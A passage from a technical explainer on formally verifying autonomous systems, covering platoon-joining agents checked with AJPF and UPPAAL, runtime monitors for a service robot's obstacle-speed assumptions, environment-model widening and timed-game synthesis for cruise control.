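| in the lane, but too far from the vehicle ahead | switches speed to automatic and waits until it is close enough |
| close enough, with automatic speed | switches steering to automatic |
| close enough, with both still manual | switches both to automatic |
| close enough, with both automatic | reports to the leader, waits for confirmation and records that it has joined |

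The goal persists until the agent believes it has joined, so plans can run more than once. If the leader withdraws its agreement halfway through, the first row applies again, and the agent returns control to the driver and sends a new request.

The same code drives both the vehicles in a racing simulator called TORCS and small outdoor rovers. In a demonstration by the University of Liverpool, a rover controlled by an agent joined a platoon of two others.

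### Why the study needs two checkers

UPPAAL checks automata, so an engineer must model a program as automata before UPPAAL can check it. Kamali and colleagues wanted evidence about the code itself, since a certification authority would have to approve the code. They therefore used program model checking, which explores the executions of the actual program.

Their tool, AJPF, extends Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs. Gwendolen runs on Java, and Java PathFinder replaces the usual Java virtual machine with one that can explore every possible execution. AJPF adds queries about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. If an execution breaks the requirement, AJPF returns that execution as a counterexample.

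AJPF does not support real time and is slow. Java PathFinder examines program states one by one, and Kamali and colleagues describe AJPF as at least ten times slower than Java PathFinder. The many possible combinations of the agent's inputs multiply the work, so the researchers restricted the inputs to sequences that the vehicle and the other agents could plausibly produce. The 2016 version of the paper reports that the agent checks took around 12 hours under this restriction. The 2017 version reports about 20 minutes but still mentions 12 hours in its conclusion, and it does not explain the improvement.

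UPPAAL checked a leader and three followers in less than 3 seconds. The check was fast because the leader handles only one request at a time, which leaves few ways for the vehicles' actions to overlap. But the UPPAAL model contains only a simplified automaton for each agent, without its beliefs or its reasons for choosing a plan.

### A property of one agent

The first requirement for joining is that a vehicle starts its lane change only once the leader has agreed. In simplified notation, Kamali and colleagues wrote it as

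□ (G join → (¬D change_lane W B agreement)),

where G means that the agent has a goal, D that it performs an action and B that it believes something. The symbol □ means "always", and W means "unless". Whenever the agent has the goal of joining, it doesn't start to change lane unless it believes it has an agreement.

Only the plan in the second row of the table starts a lane change, and its condition includes the agreement. AJPF confirmed that the program respects this condition for every sequence of inputs in its environment model, including those that interrupt a plan.

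Most of the other agent properties have a shorter form, such as "if the agent never believes that it has changed lane, it never switches to automatic speed control". A run satisfies this property if the agent forms the belief at any point, even after switching. For example, the agent could switch at 5 seconds and receive the report of a finished lane change at 12. AJPF can still find the fault if the environment model also contains a run in which the report never arrives, because the agent behaves the same way in both runs up to 5 seconds.

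The first environment model contained no such run. According to Kamali and colleagues, it reported a successful lane change whenever the agent asked for one. The agent had no plans for a failed lane change, and AJPF could not reveal this because no lane change failed in the model. They discovered the problem in simulation and corrected both the environment model and the agent. With the original model, even an agent that switched on automatic speed control immediately after ordering a lane change would have satisfied the shorter property.

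The properties also concern the agent's beliefs rather than facts. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) explains that this approach replaces "nothing bad ever happens" with "the agent never believes that something bad happens". The aim is to show that the agent never knowingly chooses an unsafe action. If a faulty sensor wrongly reports that the vehicle is in the correct lane, the agent may switch on automatic control in the wrong lane without violating any of these properties.

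### A property of the whole platoon

UPPAAL checked requirements that involve several vehicles. One is that a vehicle receives an agreement only after another has made room for it. With simplified names, the query is:

`A[] (a3.agreed && joins_ahead_of_a2) imply (a2.told && a2.gap_open)`

Here `a3` is the joining vehicle and `a2` is the one that must make room. Whenever `a3` has the leader's agreement to join ahead of `a2`, `a2` must have received the command to open a gap and reported that the gap is open. Checking a single agent couldn't establish this, because the joining agent receives only the agreement and can't determine whether the leader sent it too early.

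The query would hold vacuously if no vehicle ever received an agreement. A later study of the platoon rules this out for one follower with the query `E<> a2.join_completed`.

Kamali and colleagues describe another query as showing that the gap eventually closes again after any joining request. But this `A[]` query applies only to states in which the join has succeeded, so it doesn't check whether the gap closes after a failed lane change.

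### The theorem that combines the results

For a platoon of two vehicles, the complete system is

S = V₁ ‖ A₁ ‖ C ‖ A₂ ‖ V₂.

V₁ and V₂ are timed automata for the vehicles and their surroundings, A₁ and A₂ are the agents, C is the communication between them, and ‖ means that the parts run in parallel. V′ and C′ are versions of V and C without timing. A′ is a version of an agent that keeps its inputs and outputs but leaves out its beliefs and intentions. The agent requirements are φₐ and the timing requirements are φₜ. The theorem has three conditions:

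- AJPF shows that V₁′ ‖ A₁ ‖ C′ satisfies φₐ.
- AJPF shows that V₂′ ‖ A₂ ‖ C′ satisfies φₐ.
- UPPAAL shows that V₁ ‖ A₁′ ‖ C ‖ A₂′ ‖ V₂ satisfies φₜ.

If all three hold, S satisfies both φₐ and φₜ.

The first step of the proof uses over-approximation. A successful lane change takes between 15 and 25 seconds in V but may take any amount of time in V′. V′ therefore allows every order of events that V allows, and possibly more, so a requirement that AJPF proves for the agent with V′ and C′ also holds with V and C.

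The second step combines the agents. Each agent requirement concerns only one agent's beliefs and actions, so the separate proofs for A₁ and A₂ together cover both agents in S.

The third step replaces A′ in the UPPAAL result with A, the agents' full programs. According to the proof, the agents themselves take no time, so A and A′ have the same inputs and outputs at the same times, and the replacement cannot change whether φₜ holds. Kamali and colleagues say that the argument extends easily to more vehicles.

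### What the theorem requires

The most important condition is the claim that agents take no time. Kamali and colleagues justify it by noting that agents compute quickly and that their programs contain no timing constraints. The second reason is not enough, because an automaton without invariants may wait forever. An upper limit on the joining time can hold only if the agent's automaton must react immediately or within a set time.

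Real agents do need some time. In each cycle, a Gwendolen agent reads its inputs, selects an intention and carries out one action from it. If a join took 40 cycles of 50 milliseconds, the agent would add 2 seconds. This delay matters little when the limit is 90 seconds and the real manoeuvre takes 70, but it would break a limit with no margin. The assumption would be much riskier for emergency braking in a platoon with gaps of 0.2 seconds, so the theorem is better suited to slow manoeuvres such as joining.

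A requirement also cannot put a time limit on a belief. "The manoeuvre finishes within 5 seconds, and the agent believes it has started" is allowed, because each checker can handle one half. "Within 5 seconds, the agent believes that the manoeuvre has started" is not allowed, because AJPF cannot check timing and UPPAAL cannot check beliefs. Engineers can still use UPPAAL to check how soon an agent sends a command after receiving a message, since the message is an input and the command is an output. But they cannot check how long an agent keeps acting on an outdated belief, which matters when messages arrive late.

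The step from V′ and C′ to the full system also relies on C′ containing every message, and every sequence of messages, that A₂ can send. AJPF checks A₁ without A₂ present, so C′ has to supply all of A₂'s messages. If C′ leaves out any message or sequence, the proof for A₁ may not hold in the complete platoon. Dennis and colleagues recommend testing an agent with every possible combination of inputs, which avoids this problem. Kamali and colleagues gave up that generality to make the check fast enough, and they acknowledge that their result does not cover completely unexpected inputs.

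### The joining and leaving times

UPPAAL also confirmed limits on how long the manoeuvres take:

`A[] a2.join_completed imply (a2.process_time>=50 && a2.process_time<=90)`

The corresponding limits for leaving are 30 and 50 seconds. Kamali and colleagues describe the joining time as the sum of the waiting time for the agreement, the lane change, the closing up and the waiting time for the leader's confirmation. The first and last of these depend on another vehicle changing its gap. For leaving, only the wait for the agreement and the lane change take time. The stated durations give the following sums:

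| Step | Stated duration | Joining | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait for agreement while a gap opens | 10 ± 5 s | 5–15 s | 5–15 s |
| change lane | 20 ± 5 s | 15–25 s | 15–25 s |
| close up to the vehicle ahead | 10 ± 5 s | 5–15 s | – |
| wait for confirmation while the gap closes | 10 ± 5 s | 5–15 s | – |
| **Sum** | | **30–70 s** | **20–40 s** |
| **Limits in the queries** | | **50–90 s** | **30–50 s** |

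The upper limits are compatible with the sums, because a query may allow more time than the manoeuvre needs, but the lower limits are not. If every step can take its shortest stated time, the model contains a join that takes 30 seconds, and UPPAAL should return it as a counterexample to the lower limit of 50 seconds.

The query limits are higher than the sums by exactly 5 seconds per step. An additional delay of 5 seconds per step would fit these limits. In the 2017 version, Kamali and colleagues say that the agent's automaton includes the timing of communication, but they give no values. The limits would also fit if every step took between its middle value and 10 seconds more, so that a lane change took 20 to 30 seconds, but this contradicts their statement in the same version that automatic speed control completes its task in 5 seconds at best and 15 at worst.

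The follow-up study uses almost the same limits, 50 to under 90 seconds and 30 to under 50 seconds, and does not derive them either. The unexplained difference means that the model UPPAAL checked does not match its written description, but it does not show that the platoon is unsafe. The queries `inf{a2.join_completed}: a2.process_time` and `sup{a2.join_completed}: a2.process_time` would have returned the shortest and longest joining times in the model.

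The 90-second limit probably also excludes the time a vehicle waits while the leader is busy. If another join is under way, the vehicle could wait more than a minute for the leader to accept its request. The limit can then hold only if the vehicle's clock starts when the leader accepts.

### From the code to the automaton

The theorem assumes that A′ has the same inputs and outputs as the agent's code. In the 2016 version, Kamali and colleagues built A′ by hand. They then described its behaviour in untimed temporal formulas and used AJPF to check that the code satisfied them. This catches code behaviour that contradicts the formulas, but it misses differences between the code and A′ that the formulas do not cover.

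The 2017 version derives most of the automaton from the code. AJPF first records the agent's states while exploring the program, which produced 1,396 states and 2,361 transitions. An algorithm then simplifies them:

1. It removes internal beliefs and intentions from each state and keeps only inputs and outputs.
2. It deletes states that are now empty, of which there were 650, and connects their predecessors directly to their successors.
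3. It merges states with the same inputs and outputs and the same outgoing transitions, which leaves 174 states.

Kamali and colleagues repeatedly applied two further reductions, which brought the number down to 34. One merges states whose next states have the same inputs and outputs. As described, it does not compare what happens after those next states. Suppose two states both lead to "agreement received", but one then continues with a lane change and the other with a cancellation. Merging them could remove one of these continuations from the model, and UPPAAL could then prove a timing property that the real agent violates. Kamali and colleagues do not prove that the reduction preserves all behaviour.

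Kamali and colleagues still completed the final automaton, with 29 locations, by hand. AJPF records a state at the end of each reasoning cycle, and that state may contain both a new belief and an action, but UPPAAL needs separate locations for receiving the input and sending the command. Somebody also has to add the timing. They named full automation as the next step. A translator for another platoon planning language now generates UPPAAL models automatically, which removes copying errors but requires users to trust the translator.

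### Adding the space on the road

The first UPPAAL model treats a lane change as an event that takes time and may fail, but it does not represent where the vehicles are. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) adds a controller for the space on the road. Each vehicle has a reservation, which covers its own length and its braking distance. Before changing lane, the vehicle places a claim on the space it needs, much like using an indicator. The claim becomes a reservation only if it does not overlap with any other vehicle's claim or reservation.

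They did not need to run AJPF again, because the new controller exchanges the same messages with the agent in the same order. UPPAAL checked a platoon with a leader and four followers for deadlocks. It also confirmed that one of the followers can join and leave, that the time limits still hold, and that a vehicle never changes lane while it detects a potential collision. The last result follows partly from the model of the road, in which potential collisions can arise only while some vehicle holds a claim.

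The proof that reservations never overlap comes from a more general proof in Isabelle/HOL. It assumes that all vehicles keep their distance from those ahead and behind, and that vehicles outside the platoon follow the same rules for changing lanes. A human driver who cuts into the gap without checking violates the second assumption.

### What the checks left out

The original study assumes that vehicles always open their gaps and close up in time, so only the lane change can fail. It also leaves the speed and steering controllers to conventional engineering analysis. This division is reasonable, but it means UPPAAL did not check whether a vehicle can stop within 5 metres of the one ahead.

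Messages are never lost in the model. Kamali and colleagues argue that a platoon with unreliable communication has to dissolve anyway, but the agent they checked has no procedure for dissolving it or for keeping it safe during a temporary delay. When they considered adding both procedures, the number of states grew so much that AJPF could not verify any property. The proofs therefore do not cover a communication failure, which is when the platoon most needs correct decisions.

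The leader's handling of a failed lane change creates another risk. The leader waits for at most the combined upper time limits for making space, changing lane and closing up, then tells the vehicle behind to close the gap. The human driver may only have been slow, and could move into the gap just as it closes. None of the queries in the 2016 and 2017 versions rules this out. The time limit for a lane change is an assumption about a person, so a vehicle on the road would need a runtime monitor to detect when a driver exceeds it.

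## A service robot whose assumption about obstacle speed fails

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a running system and reports when an assumption or a requirement no longer holds. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) combines a runtime monitor with a UPPAAL proof for a mobile delivery robot. The proof shows that the robot stops in time as long as no obstacle exceeds an assumed maximum speed. When the monitor detects a faster obstacle, it makes the robot brake. The researchers then sent obstacles towards the robot at various speeds in a simulator and counted the collisions.

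### Passive safety

No robot can rule out every collision, because a person can walk into it while it stands still. Aniculaesei and colleagues therefore required only passive safety, which means that no collision occurs while the robot is moving. They took the term from Maček and colleagues (2008). A state is passively safe if at least one braking manoeuvre would bring the robot to rest without a collision. Under a stricter requirement, passive friendly safety, the robot must also leave obstacles enough room to avoid it.

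A controller can often achieve passive safety. The quarry loader could not meet its requirements against a truck that moved arbitrarily, because the truck could chase it into a corner. The loader would still be passively safe if it stopped before the truck hit it. But passive safety does not account for the harm that a stationary machine can do. A robot that stops in front of a running nurse is passively safe even if she falls over it.

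### The two automata and the query

The robot and the obstacles are points on parallel lanes. Each point has a lane number y and a position x along the lane. The obstacle automaton has three locations, `Init`, `Idle` and `Move`. The edge from `Init` to `Idle` stores the obstacle's starting position and whether the obstacle can move. In `Move`, the obstacle drives towards the robot and picks a new speed for every step, above zero and up to a maximum. The automaton returns to `Idle` when the obstacle reaches its destination.

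The robot automaton has the locations `Idle`, `Accelerate`, `Drive`, `Brake` and `Stop`. The robot accelerates to full speed and keeps driving until it nears its destination or the function `collisionDanger` returns true. It then brakes and checks whether it can continue at a lower speed or change lane. If it can do neither, it stops.

With simplified names, the query for passive safety is:

```
A[] forall (i:int[0,N-1])
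    (same_lane(i) && gap(i) > 0 && gap(i) <= 1) imply robot_speed == 0
```

Here `gap(i)` is how many positions obstacle i is ahead of the robot. The query requires the robot's speed to be zero whenever an obstacle is in the robot's lane and at most one position ahead. The query can't simply forbid the two from sharing a position, because the model lets an obstacle move through a stationary robot to represent passing it.

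This wording misses a case if an obstacle can advance two positions in one step. The obstacle could then jump from two positions ahead to the robot's position, where the condition `gap(i) > 0` is false, so the robot could still be moving without violating the query. To fix this, the modeller would have to make the positions coarse enough that no obstacle skips one, or compare the positions before and after each step.

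### The distance at which the robot brakes

The robot sees danger when the distance to an approaching obstacle falls to

d = vᵣ·t + vₒ·t + b,

where vᵣ is the robot's speed, t is its braking time, vₒ is the highest obstacle speed that the robot assumes and b is a buffer. The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is the distance that the obstacle can cover while the robot brakes. The buffer is necessary because the robot receives an obstacle's position one time step late. Aniculaesei and colleagues chose its size by experiment.

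A robot drives at 1 metre per second and needs 2 seconds to brake. It assumes that obstacles move at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and it keeps a buffer of 0.05 metres. It therefore starts to brake when an obstacle is 2 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 2.45 metres away. If the obstacle moves at 0.25 metres per second, it covers 0.5 metres while the robot brakes. By this calculation, the robot would have to start braking at 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 metres even without a buffer, so it brakes 5 centimetres too late.

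However, the formula treats the robot as if it kept its full speed while braking. A robot that slows down at a constant rate covers only half the distance, 1 metre. This leaves 1.45 metres for the obstacle, so if there is no delay for the buffer to absorb, the obstacle can move at up to 0.725 metres per second, more than three times the assumed speed, without a collision. Aniculaesei and colleagues write that if the assumed speed is too low, the robot brakes too late to avoid a collision, but this is true only of a robot without such slack.

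Slack can hide a false assumption for a long time. Tests with obstacles moving at 0.25 metres per second would all pass, and the engineers might conclude that their assumed limit of 0.2 is correct. Suppose they later correct the braking distance to 1 metre so that the robot stops less often. The robot now starts to brake at 1.45 metres, but it needs 1.5 metres for an obstacle moving at 0.25 metres per second. It is still moving at a little under 0.1 metres per second when it touches the obstacle, which violates passive safety. The violation comes from the assumed obstacle speed, since the new braking distance is correct.

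The buffer also depends on an assumption about the robot's reaction time. At a closing speed of 1.2 metres per second, 5 centimetres cover a delay of only about 0.04 seconds. Aniculaesei's doctoral thesis, *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems* (2024), replaces the experimental buffer with a calculated one. She calculates the reaction time by adding the times for recording the sensor data, processing them and sending a command to the motors. The robot keeps driving at its current speed during this time, and the obstacle approaches during both reaction and braking. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the distance in the example becomes 0.3 + 2 + 0.2 × 2.3 = 2.76 metres.

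### A monitor for the assumption

Aniculaesei and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot whose assumed maximum obstacle speed is 0.2. During the design, the real maximum is 0.15, so the assumption is true and the proof applies. When the robot is in use, the real maximum rises to 0.25, so the assumption is false and the proof no longer applies.

The monitor compares observed obstacle speeds with the assumed maximum. When it detects a faster obstacle nearby, the robot starts to brake immediately, even if the obstacle is still more than 2.45 metres away. A monitor that checked passive safety itself would report the problem too late, when an obstacle was already right in front of the moving robot.

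Engineers can build such a monitor only if they have written the assumption down. Aniculaesei argues in her thesis that engineers often skip this step, so monitors for the system's requirements cannot detect when the surroundings have changed. Her development process attaches the relevant assumptions to each safety requirement and derives a monitor from each assumption.

The robot can still meet its safety requirement when the assumption about obstacle speed fails, because an obstacle can exceed the limit far away or within the slack. The 2016 study is therefore not justified in concluding from the speed of 0.25 that the robot violated passive safety. The thesis treats the assumption and the requirement separately and gives an example in which only the assumption fails.

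Aniculaesei and colleagues translated the automata into Python by hand for the simulation and left out lane changing. UPPAAL's proof covers the automata but not the Python program. The researchers suggest automating the translation and point out that somebody would then have to verify the translator.

### Collisions in the simulator

In every test, the robot assumed a maximum obstacle speed of 0.2 metres per second. The researchers varied the actual maximum and the reaction radius, the distance within which the robot responds to a broken assumption. This radius can be shorter than the range of the sensors. The results had the following pattern:

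| Actual maximum obstacle speed | Large reaction radius | Small reaction radius |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.2 m/s | no collisions | collisions |
| moderately above 0.2 m/s | robot can stop in time | collisions |
| far above 0.2 m/s | collisions | collisions |

The collisions at permitted speeds show that the robot's safety depends on responding early enough as well as on the speed limit. If the robot in the numerical example ignored everything beyond 2 metres, it could not start to brake at 2.45 metres, and braking by the formula would no longer prevent collisions, even with slow obstacles.

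With a suitable radius, the robot also coped with some obstacles that were faster than the proof allows. The evidence for this benefit of the monitor comes from simulation, because the proof only covers obstacles up to the assumed speed. The tests compare different radii but don't include a robot without a monitor, so they don't show how many collisions the monitor prevented. The model of the surroundings was also simple, with a single moving obstacle that approached the robot head-on in its lane.

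### Why detection can come too late

The monitor helps only if it detects a fast obstacle while the robot still has room to stop. In the numerical example, the formula without its buffer requires 2 metres for the robot and 2 metres more for every metre per second of obstacle speed. With a reaction radius of 3 metres, the robot could therefore cope with obstacles moving at up to 0.5 metres per second if the monitor recognised them instantly.

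A monitor that receives only positions needs at least two of them to calculate the obstacle's speed. If this takes half a second, the robot drives another half metre and the obstacle also comes closer. The obstacle speed that the robot can tolerate then falls from 0.5 to 0.2 metres per second, which is the speed it assumed anyway, so the monitor no longer makes the robot any safer.

Measuring speed over a shorter interval makes the result less reliable. If each position can be wrong by 1 centimetre and the monitor compares two positions a tenth of a second apart, the calculated speed can be wrong by 0.2 metres per second. A parked trolley could then appear to be moving at the speed limit. Comparing positions a full second apart reduces the error to 0.02 metres per second, but the robot travels a metre in that time.

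Even a perfect speed sensor could not detect a violation before it happens. An obstacle might approach at 0.1 metres per second, within the assumed limit, and then accelerate to 0.5 when it is 2.5 metres away. At that speed the formula requires a distance of 3 metres. The obstacle automaton picks a new speed at every step, so the model includes such sudden changes, but only up to the assumed maximum.

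How the monitor runs can add further delay. Aniculaesei distinguishes synchronous monitors, which make the robot wait after every event, from asynchronous ones, which run at their own pace. An asynchronous monitor interferes less with the robot but may report a violation late. An offline monitor reads recorded data after the trip, so it can help engineers correct an assumption but cannot stop the robot.

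Predictive monitors use a description of possible behaviour to warn before a violation occurs. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020), an overview of verification methods, points out that the system can then prevent the violation instead of only reporting it. For the service robot, such a monitor could calculate how fast each obstacle might be moving by the time it arrives. The monitor would need a new assumption about the environment, a limit on how quickly obstacles accelerate.

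### One description for the proof and the monitor

If engineers write an assumption separately for the model and the monitor, the two versions may differ. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, avoided this by generating both from a single description. Instead of UPPAAL, they used AJPF, the agent-program checker used in the platoon study. Their first example is an agent that controls a car's speed.

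The agent receives four pieces of information: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. The widest environment model allows all 16 combinations at every step. Ferrando and colleagues reduced these to 10 by assuming that the driver never uses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe.

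A trace expression represents the assumptions as a formula that defines which sequences of events may occur. One program turns this expression into Java code that supplies the agent with permitted inputs during model checking. Another uses it to monitor the running system. After each event, the monitor determines which events may come next and reports an error if a different one arrives.

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, added a simpler language for the assumptions and a second example, a simulation of the Mars rover Curiosity. The assumptions made each check much cheaper:

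| | All combinations of inputs | With assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 2018 | 4,906 states, 32 min 17 s | 1,677 states, 8 min 22 s |
| Cruise control, 2021 | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s |
| Mars rover, 2021 | out of memory | 10,438 states, 51 s |

The property for the car was that, once it believes the road is safe, it will always eventually believe so again or be braking. Ferrando and colleagues also tested an agent that never overrides its driver. This agent fails the check when all combinations of inputs are allowed, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from braking. It passes if drivers are assumed to accelerate only when it is safe. The researchers then violated this assumption in a simulator by accelerating in an unsafe situation, which caused a crash.

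The proof for this agent holds only if the driver is careful. The monitor recorded the violation at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, so the engineers could see that the car no longer met the proof's conditions. Nothing in this experiment acted on the monitor's report, so it did not make the car safer.

An assumption can also be too strict for ordinary use. The 2021 version of the cruise control example replaces the rule about the two pedals with a rule that the car never reaches the speed limit unless the driver has accelerated first. But the agent can accelerate by itself, and its goal is to bring the car up to the speed limit. The monitor would therefore report a violation on a normal trip in which the driver never touches the accelerator. The proof does not cover such a trip either, although cruise control is mainly meant for driving without the accelerator.

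In the rover example, one assumption is that the mast is open after the command to open it. Ferrando and colleagues made the mast fail in the simulation. The monitor reported the failure only when the rover carried out its next action, a turn of the wheels, because a trace expression fixes the order of events but not the time between them. If the rover had waited for the mast and done nothing else, the monitor would not have reported the failure. A timed automaton could use an invariant to set a deadline for the mast to open.

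The monitor adds little overhead. It took on average about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the car and 0.68 for the rover, and memory use hardly changed. The overhead per event did not grow with the length of the run.

Sharing one description keeps the proof and the monitor consistent if both translations are correct. Ferrando and colleagues wrote in 2018 that future work should argue, and ideally prove, that the generated Java environment behaves as the trace expression specifies. Developers also have to choose the assumptions themselves, test the system with the monitor running, and revise and recheck the assumptions after each violation.

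### Widening the environment in steps

Chen and Jiang (2021), in *Environment Modeling During Model Checking of Cyber-Physical Systems*, try to find the gaps in an environment model before the system is in use. They start with narrow models written by people who know the application, and widen them with three rules:

- **Longer intervals.** The rule lowers the earliest time at which an event may happen and raises the latest.
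- **Merging.** If two automata differ only in their time limits, one automaton with the lower minimum and the higher maximum replaces both.
- **Independence.** If one part of the environment waits for a signal from another part, and the system under check cannot observe that signal, the rule removes the wait.

Each rule produces an over-approximation of the old model. Applying the rules repeatedly builds a tree with the original models as its leaves and the widest model at its root. UPPAAL checks the root first. If the query holds there, it holds for every model in the tree. Otherwise, UPPAAL moves down to the narrower models, and the method returns counterexamples from the narrowest models where the query still fails, which are easier to understand because they contain fewer artificial events.

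Chen and Jiang's example is an autonomous car at a crossing with traffic lights and one pedestrian. They start with two models of the pedestrian. In the first, the pedestrian obeys the lights and takes 1 to 4 seconds to cross. In the second, the pedestrian may also cross on red. They widen the crossing time to 0 to 10 seconds in the first model and 1 to 15 seconds in the second, then remove the first model's dependence on the lights and merge the two. The query `A[] not (P.Crossing and C.Crossing)` checks that the pedestrian and the car are never on the crossing together.

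The car in the example has a deliberately faulty controller that drives whenever its light is green. UPPAAL found two kinds of violation. In one, the pedestrian walks onto the road on red while the car is already crossing. In the other, the pedestrian starts on green but is still on the road when the lights change and the car sets off. This second case did not occur in the original model because its obedient pedestrian always crossed within 4 seconds.

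Chen and Jiang then added a narrower model with only the slow pedestrians and got the same collision, which confirmed that the long crossing time was the cause. When a counterexample looks implausible, experts can likewise model only the suspicious behaviour and decide whether it could happen on a real road. The original limit of 4 seconds would have failed this test, since an elderly person may well need longer.

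The controller can prevent the second counterexample by waiting until the pedestrian has left the road, which the car can observe. No controller that ever uses the crossing can prevent the first, because the pedestrian may step onto the road after the car has entered it. The query is therefore too strict for this environment. A controller might be able to satisfy a query for passive safety, which would require the car to be stationary in any collision.

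Chen and Jiang write that a system that passes the check at the root is safe under all possible environment conditions. This is true only for the conditions in the root model, where every pedestrian still leaves the road within 15 seconds. They note that further widening could extend the model.

The method needs up to one UPPAAL check for each model in the tree, or six in the example and one more for the slow pedestrian. The wide models usually take longer to check because they allow more behaviour. Chen and Jiang give no running times, so their small example doesn't show how checking time would grow for a busy junction. The original models may differ only in their time limits, and the order of applying the rules can change which counterexamples the method finds.

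### Choosing how wide the environment should be

A narrow environment model makes the check easier, but the proof stops applying as soon as something slightly unusual happens. The service robot's model assumes that obstacles move at no more than 0.2 metres per second, while people in a hospital walk at around 1.4 metres per second. The monitor would detect a violation whenever somebody walked towards the robot, and the robot would keep stopping for harmless encounters.

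With a wider model of the environment, fewer events break the assumption, but the robot has to prepare for worse ones. If it assumes an obstacle speed of 1.4 metres per second, then by the formula it has to brake at 4.85 metres instead of 2.45. In a busy corridor it would hardly move. It would still satisfy the query for passive safety, so the engineers also need a query that checks whether the robot reaches its destination. In the widest models that query fails because someone may block the corridor forever.

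The robot can also adapt to a wider environment by driving more slowly. At half its speed and with the same brakes, it needs only 1 second to stop. By the formula, it then has to start braking at 0.5 + 1.4 + 0.05 = 1.95 metres, even for people at walking pace, but deliveries take twice as long.

Widening the assumption about obstacle speed in steps can help engineers set the monitor's threshold. In a UPPAAL model with positions 1 metre apart, an obstacle limited to 0.2 metres per second takes at least 5 seconds to move from one position to the next. Lowering this minimum to 4 seconds allows obstacle speeds up to 0.25 metres per second. The engineers could keep lowering it until the query fails, then set the monitor to the highest speed for which UPPAAL confirmed the query. If the model includes the robot's gradual braking, this speed could be close to 0.7 metres per second. The monitor would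 then ignore many obstacles that exceed the original limit but pose no danger.

### Assumptions that a monitor cannot check

A monitor receives information only through the robot's sensors, so it can't measure the speed of a trolley behind a closed door. The service robot, too, reacts only to what is in front of it. If a laser scanner fails to detect a glass door, a monitor that uses the same scanner will miss it too. In the framework of Ferrando and colleagues, the monitor receives what the sensor software reports to the agent. If this software wrongly reports that the road is safe, the monitor classifies the driver's acceleration as permitted.

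A monitor can never detect that certain assumptions are false. One example is "the driver eventually releases the pedal", because however long the monitor waits, the driver may still release it later. Ferrando and colleagues explain this problem for temporal formulas in general. Adding a deadline solves it, since a monitor can detect that the driver has not released the pedal within 10 seconds. The monitor also cannot check assumptions that nobody has written down, such as one about how well the robot's wheels grip a wet floor.

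### When stopping is not safe

The service robot can respond to every alarm by braking, because a stationary robot satisfies its requirement. But a lorry that brakes hard in a platoon with 5-metre gaps may cause the collision that the monitor was meant to prevent, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a person or a failsafe system, or having the system reason about whether it is still safe. A person needs time to understand the situation, but when the robot in the numerical example is 2.5 metres from an obstacle approaching at 0.25 metres per second, they would collide after 2 seconds if the robot didn't brake.

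A failsafe system also depends on assumptions. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe a design by Phan and colleagues that avoids collisions by switching from an advanced controller to a simpler one, but its guarantee covers only stationary obstacles. To be useful after an alarm, the fallback must work under a wider range of conditions than the original proof assumed, and from every state in which the alarm can occur. The same is true of shields, which replace a learned controller's unsafe choices with safe ones.

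UPPAAL can check such a fallback separately. The model would start with a fast obstacle at the reaction radius and the robot at full speed, and the query would check whether the robot always stops before contact. If the check fails, braking may still reduce the force of the impact, but the engineers cannot claim that the monitor keeps the robot passively safe. They would have to increase the reaction radius, lower the robot's speed or keep the robot out of places where people move that fast.

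## Cruise control computed as a game against the car ahead

In the cases so far, engineers designed a controller and a model checker searched for a run in which it failed. When UPPAAL found such a run, as it did for the wheel loader, the engineers had to repair the controller and check it again. In synthesis, the engineer instead describes the machine, its surroundings and the requirement, and the tool computes a controller that meets the requirement.

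UPPAAL treats this problem as a timed game, which is a network of timed automata whose edges belong to two players. The controller decides when to take its edges, and the environment decides when to take the rest. A strategy lists the moves that the controller may make in each state. The strategy is winning if following it ensures that the requirement holds, whatever the environment does within the limits of its automata.

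For a safety requirement, the tool can find a winning strategy by elimination:

1. Start with all states that satisfy the requirement.
2. Remove every state in which the environment can answer each of the controller's moves with one that leads out of the set.
3. Repeat the second step until no more states drop out.

In each remaining state, the controller may make any move that keeps the game within the remaining states, however the environment responds. This gives the most permissive strategy, because any other move would let the environment win. UPPAAL TIGA, the UPPAAL branch for timed games, does this kind of computation with zones.

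If the computation removes the initial state from the set of winning states, no controller can meet the requirement in that model. An ordinary counterexample shows only that the controller being checked can fail, and a better one might avoid the failure. Solving the game for the quarry loader and a truck that could drive anywhere would have shown that the task was impossible.

### Two cars in one lane

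In the cruise control problem, a car called Ego follows a car called Front. In 2015, Larsen, Mikučionis and Taankvist used UPPAAL STRATEGO, which combines game solving with learning, to find how Ego can avoid a crash no matter what Front does, and which of the safe ways of driving takes Ego as far as possible without overtaking. Aalborg University's *Safe and Optimal Cruise Control* documents their model. Larsen (2017) presented both problems in a talk about cruise control.

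Both cars choose an acceleration once per second. Ego chooses first, without knowing what Front will do, and Front may then choose the worst possible response. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) gives the limits for a later version of the game. Each car can accelerate at −2, 0 or 2 metres per second squared, and its speed stays between −10 and 20 metres per second, so both cars can reverse. The original example probably has the same speed limits, because the relative speeds in its simulations reach exactly 30 metres per second.

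The distance between the cars must always exceed 5 metres. The plain query `A[] distance > 5` fails, since nothing stops Ego from driving into Front. When Ego chose its accelerations at random, about 85 per cent of simulated runs violated the limit within 100 seconds. The query

`strategy safe = control: A[] dist > 5`

asks for a winning strategy instead, and UPPAAL finds one. The word `control` turns the query into a game.

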